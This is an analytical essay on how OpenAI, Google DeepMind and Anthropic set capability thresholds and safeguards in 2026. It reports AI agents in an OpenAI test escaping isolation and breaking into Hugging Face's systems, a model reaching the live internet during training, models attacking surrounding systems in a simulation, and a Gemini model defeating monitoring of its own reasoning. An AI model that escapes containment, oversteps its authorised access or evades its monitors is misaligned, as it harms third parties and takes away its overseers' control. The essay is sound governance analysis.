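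The band between High and Critical is also wide. A model reaches High when it can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and Critical when it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems by itself. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. GPT-5.3-Codex was at High in February, GPT-5.6 Sol was still at High in July, and OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical on 1 September.

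OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. For GPT-5.6, for instance, it added classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect abuse. These additions should have kept residual risk below the peak that the sawtooth predicts, but the framework didn't require OpenAI to make them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and made it public. The following week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI later attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol.

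Sol was at High. Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated Critical, was not involved, so none of the models in the test could have been above High. The research model's real ability may still have been closer to Critical than Sol's was.

The known harm was unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face and other third parties, which is a serious breach but very far from severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but it does test whether the safeguards at High worked and covered enough.

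| Safeguards | When High requires them | During the July test |
|---|---|---|
| Security, including isolation of workloads and network controls | Always | Failed to contain the agents |
| Protection against misuse | External release | OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test |
| Protection against misalignment | Large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring did not yet cover all runs with tools |

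The first row points to a failure of safeguards that OpenAI already required. OpenAI had promised several layers of defence for models at High, along with continuous monitoring of security logs and staff on call around the clock. It had also warned in the 2025 framework that a model at High in cybersecurity, if it could also work alone for long periods, might bypass the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

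The other two rows show a gap in the safeguards required at High. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. But High required misuse safeguards only for models that went to outside users, so OpenAI could reduce them in an internal test without breaking the rule. It is unclear whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". This doubt would not have arisen at Critical, which requires safeguards during development.

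OpenAI had a good reason to reduce the refusals, since arguing that a model is unable to do something depends on testing a version that cooperates. But this means a developer establishes a model's level by running it in its most dangerous condition, when containment and monitoring are the only safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July with its expanded monitoring. In the replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated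 environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

A replay favours the new system, because OpenAI designed it knowing what had happened. Better evidence came in September, when another model reached the live internet during training. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed a second time, but this time staff could investigate while the run was still going.

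The July incident most likely happened because security controls required at High failed and other protections that might have caught the failure weren't mandatory for an internal test. Extending the High safeguards to internal tests would have helped regardless of where the Critical threshold was set, while lowering that threshold would have helped only if it then covered the research model.

OpenAI did extend them, and by 18 August it required the new monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. This amounts to an extra tier between High and Critical, defined by a particular model instead of a described capability. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watched. Karnofsky's argument for waiting applies to a burden that large,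 but OpenAI decided that the monitoring was worth the computing power for models it still rated below Critical.

### Astra crosses into Critical

On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work with the model unless that work met stricter security requirements, and it began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. Claude Opus 4 also received stronger safeguards because of doubt about its capabilities.

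The formal decision came on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws. Astra again did much better than Sol.

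OpenAI published two results that compare Astra's behaviour with Sol's.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task | 56% | 0% |

Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of the jailbreak requests, and Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent. If refusals were the only protection and risk were proportional to the number of requests that got through, Sol would be the riskier release unless Astra was at least 4.8 times as dangerous per request. Astra may well be that dangerous, and both models have other safeguards, including classifiers that block requests the model would answer. But some of the weaknesses that OpenAI fixed for Astra, which is above the threshold, had remained in Sol, which is below it.

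The second row comes from a simulation based on the July incident, run without the safeguards of normal use. The more capable model behaved better, which suggests that the danger of unauthorized action doesn't simply rise with capability. OpenAI designed the test after training Astra to respect restrictions, so the result may not carry over to other situations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and it planned to extend access to people doing defensive work.

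In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the July intrusion, and held back a larger run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. But it never stopped all development of Astra, and by the time it formally designated the model Critical, it had already decided that the new safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore settled the standard for Critical while preparing Astra for launch, when it had the strongest commercial reason to find its safeguards sufficient.

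### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it judged Astra by the thresholds of April 2025. On 18 August it had promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

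OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 before the intrusion, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said at the time "remains the foundation". The May document applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. It therefore mostly excludes research models that never leave the company, though an incident like the one in July might fall under the exception.

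By November OpenAI had changed its practice considerably. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

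These reviews could reduce gap risk because they depend on a model's stage of development as well as its capability, so a model just below a threshold would still have to pass one before more people could use it. How much they reduce the risk depends on the criteria for passing, so outsiders could judge this only if OpenAI published those criteria.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI weaken the safeguards it requires at High or Critical if another developer releases a comparable model without them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

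- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another. OpenAI's version is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which also applied when a competitor was about to pass a threshold.

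The earlier worked example illustrates what the clause could permit. If threshold A stands for High and threshold B for Critical, inherent risk is 1 in 10,000 a year at High and 1 in 100 a year at Critical. In this example, OpenAI's safeguards reduce that risk by a factor of 100. A competitor then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards only halve the risk, and OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards until they reduce the risk by a factor of 5.

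| OpenAI's model | Residual risk before | Residual risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Just above High | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Just below Critical | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

The weakened safeguards raise the risk from OpenAI's model twentyfold at both ends of the band. The clause applies only to models that have reached a threshold, but most of the danger it adds is just below the next threshold, where inherent risk is highest and the weakened safeguards are still the only ones in force.

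Whether this breaks the first condition depends on how attackers behave. If they would all use the competitor's model anyway, total risk hardly changes. If each model adds a separate chance of disaster, the total just below Critical rises from 51 to 70 in 10,000, a 37 percent increase that most people would call meaningful.

Even a stricter reading would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI considered anything up to a 10 percent increase in total risk too small to matter. It could then weaken its safeguards from a hundredfold reduction in risk to about sixteenfold, and its own model would pose six times the risk it did before. OpenAI could weaken them further if the competitor were less careful. If the competitor had no safeguards at all, the same 10 percent would let OpenAI go down to about ninefold.

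The condition also applies to each change separately. If five developers applied it in turn and each added 10 percent, total risk would rise by 61 percent, although no single increase looked large. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the developer it compares itself with, so it can't drop to the lowest standard in the industry, but it can move most of the way there.

OpenAI also takes competitors into account, with fewer conditions, when its advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A competitor's dangerous model could therefore make OpenAI's residual risk look acceptable without a formal change to the required safeguards, and so without the public acknowledgement that such a change requires.

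The clause does not change the High threshold for biology, because OpenAI measures that threshold against the tools of 2021. If OpenAI used current tools instead, the threshold would rise whenever a competitor released a stronger model, and so would the risk accepted below it.

OpenAI has since argued that common standards would reduce this pressure. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits on capability, which developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September, and said shared rules would let developers be careful without falling behind. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

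OpenAI proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Anthropic had planned to track effective compute in a similar way. Such measures miss gains made after training, so the other evaluations would have to detect those gains.

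## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and added lower tier

OpenAI dropped its lower risk levels in 2025, but in April 2026 version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a tier below the company's main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). At a CCL, a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need. The new Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) are for harm that is "significant" but not "severe".

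### Acceptable by rule

Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and deployment if the model reaches no threshold of either kind, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to significant or severe harm. This turns the inability argument into a standing rule. It also makes explicit that Google DeepMind accepts whatever risk a model carries just below the lowest threshold in each domain. Readers mostly have to infer Anthropic's and OpenAI's tolerance for such risk from what their policies don't require.

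Google DeepMind doesn't say how large that risk may be. In principle it could, since it defines its misuse CCLs by "additional expected harm at severe scale", and any estimate of expected harm includes a probability. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company estimated the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios, using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. The company called these estimates highly uncertain, used them to prioritize scenarios, and didn't publish them. It made no such estimates for AI research, because the threats were abstract and had no historical data.

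The older CCLs were slightly easier to check. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) lists a cyber CCL for models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold, and an AI research CCL that gives a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. Both figures had disappeared by November. Outsiders could at least have argued about whether a model had cut an attacker's costs tenfold, although that figure isn't a risk tolerance.

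### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses test results, expert assessments and other information to set an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each CCL. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the two a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. The buffer therefore has to be as wide as the progress expected between rounds, which was also the idea behind Anthropic's sixfold margin. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

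This protects mainly against overshoot. How much it reduces gap risk depends on the testing interval and on how fast risk grows, and version 3.1 specifies neither. In the earlier worked example, where inherent risk grows tenfold a year, testing every six months would require an alert threshold at about 32 percent of the risk at the CCL. A model just below that threshold could pose about that much risk without prompting any response.

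When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the CCL, brings in outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on the framework's mitigations for models at a CCL. But if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model's capabilities are still far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

That can be reasonable, because a test may prove much easier than the real task it stands for, and an alert that goes off too early is not much use. But the company makes this judgement itself, after seeing the result, and Anthropic's yellow lines had the same weakness. If a developer acts at an inherent risk of 3 in 100,000 a year, as in the worked example, and then moves the alert to 6 in 100,000, the peak risk before the new safeguards are in place doubles, even though the CCL hasn't changed and the developer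 has broken no rule.

### What each tier requires

| Requirement | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold set below it | No | Yes |
| Residual risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Internal approval before general release | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Security for the weights | Whatever the company judges adequate | A recommended level |
| Informing governments | No stated aim | An aim, if the risk to public safety is material and unmitigated |

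At both tiers, the residual risk assessment may cover how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how likely misuse is, how widely the company plans to release the model, and what other companies' public models can already do. At a CCL, the company must also write a safety case.

For the misuse CCLs, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second of the security levels defined by RAND, a research organization, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. For the AI research CCLs, it recommends level 3 or 4. These recommendations aren't binding even at a CCL. The company may decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The safety case is therefore the firmest difference between the tiers.

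*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, welcomes the lower tier because earlier versions of the framework tied most mitigations to the CCLs. The reviewer's main complaint about the CBRN tier is that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm. The two CBRN definitions are otherwise very similar, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the thresholds are or how much the lower tier reduces the peak risk.

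The CBRN tiers also differ in the size of the harm, not its probability, so they could miss some dangerous models. Suppose severe harm starts at 1,000 deaths. One model adds a 1 in 100 chance a year of an attack that kills 100 people, or one expected death a year. Another adds a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 10,000, or ten expected deaths a year. The first model fits the description of the TCL. The second would reach neither tier if Google DeepMind judged it just short of the CCL and it gave no help with smaller attacks, even though its expected harm is ten times as high. Most models that help with a large attack would probably help with a smaller one too, so the TCL should catch most of these cases.

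### An old threshold renamed

The other TCL concerns a model that might act against its developer. A model reaches it when it is good enough at discovering and using details of its own deployment, and at evading basic oversight, that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" without further mitigations. The company then conducts periodic assessments, which also cover high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. It may accept the model without new safeguards if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to undermine human control.

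The GovAI reviewer considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right, but finds its definition vague and the tests for it unclear. But Google DeepMind used almost the same definition in 2025 for a CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which it tested with eleven challenges in situational awareness and four in stealth. In one challenge, a model working in customer support had to break rules to resolve more tickets without a monitoring system catching it.

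The change of label has made the threshold more useful in one way, because it now has explicit criteria for accepting the risk. In November 2025, Google DeepMind regarded the threshold as exploratory and attached no such criteria. But version 3.1 has no equivalent of the former Level 2, which covered models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs and written reasoning. The CCLs above the stealth tier now measure a model's contribution to AI research, so a model could become much better at evading oversight without reaching any level that requires a safety case.

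### No lower tier for cyber

Google DeepMind has no TCL for cyber or harmful manipulation, though it says it may add more TCLs as its threat modelling develops. The omission is understandable for manipulation, because the research is new and the company calls even its CCL exploratory. It is harder to defend for cyber, the domain where Gemini models have spent longest above an alert threshold.

Google DeepMind once had a second cyber threshold that could have served as a starting point for a TCL. As of August 2025, a model would reach this threshold, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, if it drastically reduced the cost of complete attacks on organizations with limited security. By November, only the threshold for high-impact attacks remained. A model that makes attacks on small, poorly defended organizations cheap could do significant but not severe harm, which is the kind of harm TCLs are meant to cover.

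### Choosing safeguards late

Google DeepMind also may wait until a model reaches a threshold to decide on specific mitigations, because it can't always anticipate what future models will need. This doesn't have to expose the public, since an internal governance body must normally approve the residual risk before the model's external release. But for the misuse thresholds, which include cyber, the company requires deployment mitigations only for external release, so development and internal use can continue while it decides. This exemption could matter, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test.

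Late decisions also prevent outsiders from predicting the next peak, because nobody can estimate the effect of safeguards the company hasn't chosen.

The company defends its approach by arguing that mitigations should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar case for the framework's previous version, saying it had sharpened the CCLs to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The framework applies this principle most concretely to security. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend more than Level 2+ for cyber, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. It recommends Level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, because whoever stole it might soon develop far more powerful capabilities.

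This is a good argument for having several tiers, since safety cases take work and it makes sense to reserve them for the worst risks. It also resembles Karnofsky's cost argument. But without a stated risk tolerance, people can disagree widely about which safeguards are proportionate and have no way to settle it. The company also weighs innovation in this judgement and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

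A proportionate approach can include mitigations before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework says that the company applies them at that stage "where appropriate", and the company had already done so with several models. For misuse, Shah and colleagues had suggested waiting until a model reaches the threshold.

### Which Gemini models set off alerts

| Model | Alert thresholds reached | Response |
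|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cyber | Mitigations and more frequent testing |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cyber and CBRN | As above, plus new CBRN safeguards and a safety case |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber | Harder tests, with mitigations kept for cyber and CBRN |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Cyber | Additional tests, with mitigations kept for cyber and CBRN |

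Google DeepMind eventually concluded that none of these models had reached a CCL. All four came out before TCLs existed.

The alert system worked best with Deep Think. Eight internal and seven external experts tested how much the model would help an attacker with few resources, and estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some stages. Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL, so it released Deep Think with interventions to block dangerous answers, automated monitoring backed by human review, and procedures for disabling abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed a safety case before launch, and weight security already met the level the CCL then required. As with Claude Opus 4, the developer applied the stronger safeguards because it was unsure, and later analysis found that the model had been below the threshold.

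Three months later, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on virology troubleshooting. During those three months, Google DeepMind had redefined the CCL in terms of expected harm, rather than a substantial increase in a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The company described the updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

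Some evidence supported a less alarming reading. Red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro offered minimal uplift over the web, mostly by saving time. Google DeepMind also looked at early results from a laboratory trial with novices, probably the one that Hong and colleagues later published. But because the definition and the model changed together, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from each. Google DeepMind kept its CBRN mitigations as a precaution, so the new definition probably added little risk in this case. However, the alert process doesn't require that precaution for models below the alert threshold.

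In cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, though it had more tools and longer runs. Each challenge tested a single difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google DeepMind then used 13 new challenges that simulated whole attacks to test whether the model had reached the CCL. The model completed none of them from start to finish, and the company concluded that it was below the CCL.

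This result is better evidence about autonomy than about uplift. A model that completes four stages of a five-stage attack scores zero, even though a human attacker could do the fifth. Google DeepMind itself holds that partly automating the key skills can make attacks cheaper, and Gemini 3 Pro had just shown most of those skills one at a time. The sample was also small, so a model that could solve one in five such challenges would still fail all 13 about 5 percent of the time.

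The cyber alert has been on since Gemini 2.5 Pro. An alert should mean that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment, but Google DeepMind has since assessed several more models and placed each of them below the CCL. The alert may have been set cautiously, or the redefined CCL may be harder to reach. Either way, the alert no longer distinguishes one model from the next. A TCL for cyber, with its own required assessment, would be more informative about a model's capabilities.

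### Models released since April 2026

Google DeepMind cleared two smaller models by comparing them with an older one. The May model card *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports no material increase in relevant capabilities over Gemini 3.1 Pro and concludes that the new model is unlikely to reach any CCL. The company ran extra cyber tests because of the earlier alerts, and Google's *Gemini 3.5* announcement mentions stronger cyber and CBRN safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), from July, uses the same comparison.

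Neither card mentions TCLs. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, two months before it introduced them, and judged the model only against the CCLs and their alert thresholds. This hardly matters for stealth, because 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold for the old CCL, which had nearly the same definition. It matters more for CBRN, where the February tests found that 3.1 Pro could give "highly accurate and actionable information" but failed at critical stages. That could describe a model below the CCL and above the TCL. Under version 3.1, a model's risk is acceptable by default only if the model has reached neither level, so a comparison with the CCLs alone cannot establish that a model meets this condition. Google DeepMind may have checked the TCL without publishing the result.

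Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), on its new frontier model, contains separate CBRN assessments for the CCL and the TCL. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the summary of the frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". Google DeepMind had said in 2025 that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a CCL, it would mitigate accordingly.

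According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google first gave a version of Argon without cyber guardrails to trusted outside defenders and its own teams. It planned to release Argon more widely after strengthening its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse. Releasing a model in stages reduces risk by limiting who can use it, so this can work even when the company is unsure how capable the model is. It does less about misalignment, because a misaligned model could act against its developer during internal use.

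thezvi reports that Argon is much more often aware that it is being tested, which makes a low score on a dangerous task less reassuring. Argon can also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. This ability is close to the one described in Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, a level Google DeepMind has since removed.

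## Anthropic's weapons and research thresholds in 2026

Anthropic was loosening the link between thresholds and safeguards while Google DeepMind was adding a tier below its thresholds. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with a list of measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do. It also set out a more demanding list for the whole industry, which Anthropic won't commit to following alone.

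Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moved. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### From lists of controls to Risk Reports

Version 3 has four thresholds. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. The other two cover automated research and misaligned models that people rely on in high-stakes work. For each threshold, Anthropic describes the argument a developer should be able to make, rather than the controls it must have. At CB-2, for example, a developer should argue convincingly that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still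 uses the ASL labels, but only for protections it already has.

Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. For each kind of threat, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires it to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if competitors' models make its contribution to that risk look small.

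This answers part of the complaint about gap risk. Google DeepMind deems a model acceptable if it is below every threshold, whereas Anthropic has to discuss how much risk such a model carries. Anthropic can also raise its risk estimate when no model has crossed a threshold. In June it rated the misalignment risk from its newest model as very low. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which also covered Model 2, an internal system the company didn't plan to release.

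The report also disclosed a failure in Anthropic's existing safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that this discovery worsened the company's assessment of the risk from known weapons. Safeguards reduce the residual risk of a model above a threshold only where they are running, and outsiders may learn from a Risk Report when they were not running.

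Anthropic hasn't said what probability "low" or "very low" stands for. For 16 days in June, a system card's summary gave the misalignment risk as "low", while the full assessment gave "very low". Without figures, outsiders couldn't tell how large the mistake was. No rating requires Anthropic to stop. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of what competitors are doing, it must analyse the competition and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

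Anthropic therefore has to discuss gap risk in its Risk Reports, but the reports don't limit that risk. The new thresholds also make the gap harder for outsiders to see. In 2025, anyone could compare the list of ASL-3 protections with those Sonnet 4 had. Now the recommended standard is a strong argument, and Anthropic warns that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

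### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic made the change partly because thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". By February 2026 its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

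Anthropic had hoped that a model clearly crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, it was repeatedly unsure whether a threshold had been crossed, and added safeguards as a precaution. That protected its own models but made a weak case for anyone else to do the same.

Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a good reason to act before there is proof, which was the point of the 2025 "cannot rule out" rule. It is a weaker reason to give up firm commitments, because a wider safety buffer would also address it. Anthropic's other two reasons are stronger. It found the political climate hostile to safety regulation, and it thought one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

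### The weapons evidence for Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to vetted partners.

CB-1 uses the same standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, which is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background. For this threshold, Anthropic set scores on several automated tests that would indicate notable capability.

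| Test | Notable mark | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.56 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 of 10 |

Mythos 5 reached two of the four marks. It scored slightly below two earlier models on the first task, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that skipped steps on the scoring rubric. Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident that the model had reached CB-1, but treated the threshold as crossed because experts had found the model strong and there was no compelling evidence against this.

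On 26 May, two weeks before the release, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2. Under the February definition, a model reached the threshold if it significantly helped attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now a model must substitute for scarce human expertise, enabling a team with perhaps millions of dollars and some recent PhDs to do the whole job, from design to dissemination, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

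The revised threshold is easier to reach in that the harm now only has to match COVID-19, but harder in that significant help is no longer enough. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which would come close to meeting the February wording if the weapons were destructive enough. Anthropic said it had revised the definition to track the threat better. Replacing a specialist is a clearer standard than "significant" help, but a model can now help a great deal and stay below CB-2.

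The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six PhD biologists each worked with a language model expert and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three teams that included a specialist in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

With only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five even if all the teams had been equally good. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how the specialists would have compared with the generalists without it. But specialists would normally expect a clear advantage on a problem in their own field, and there was no sign of one.

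Mythos 5 also did better than most human participants at designing RNA sequences and predicting their behaviour. Several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, though it said this was "much less clear" than for earlier models and put Mythos 5 near the border. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. In a separate trial, five teams planned catastrophic attacks with its help, and every plan had critical gaps.

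### Safeguards added below CB-2

Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers for advanced biology research. When they trigger in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. If the classifiers work well, the public gets roughly the same biology help as before Fable 5 came out, so the new model adds little risk through ordinary use. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full capabilities.

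If the model had reached CB-2, Anthropic would have had to do little more than this. Its own plan for that level is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers. The industry recommendations go further and call for security roughly at RAND's level 4. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security for Mythos 5. It admitted that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected biology capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but didn't think such states were prioritizing this.

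The gap just below CB-2 is therefore mainly in security. Anthropic rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty.

Anthropic has since made the same judgement several times. It placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the public version. It also applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

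In November, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have put the model over the threshold. Without an answer, models could improve a little at a time and be judged "not quite there" indefinitely.

### Does one missing step keep a model below the threshold?

A critic argued in June 2026 that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards a finding that the model hasn't crossed, even when companies act in good faith, because companies can only test for them indirectly. A company needs evidence covering nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed, but it can conclude the opposite by pointing to one step that is missing or uncertain.

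If a model can't help with one step of a weapons project, that can be a good reason to call it safe, but only if the attackers can't do that step themselves. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a team without the model has a 50 percent chance of completing each of the first four. The model raises each of those chances to 90 percent but doesn't help with the fifth step.

| Team's own chance at the fifth step | Whole project without the model | Whole project with it |
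|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.7% |

In both rows, the model makes success about ten times as likely, even though it doesn't help with one step. In the first row, the team's chance of success rises to one in three, yet a company could truthfully report that the model can't do the job from end to end. In the second, the step without help keeps the absolute risk fairly low.

Anthropic counted it in the model's favour that getting the best results usually takes substantial expertise in science and in language models. But the attackers in the CB-2 definition are a well-funded team with recent PhDs, so they already have much of the scientific expertise and might also supply some of the judgement that the model lacks. They would find it harder to supply world-class originality, so the model's weakness there is better evidence that it falls short of the CB-2 threshold.

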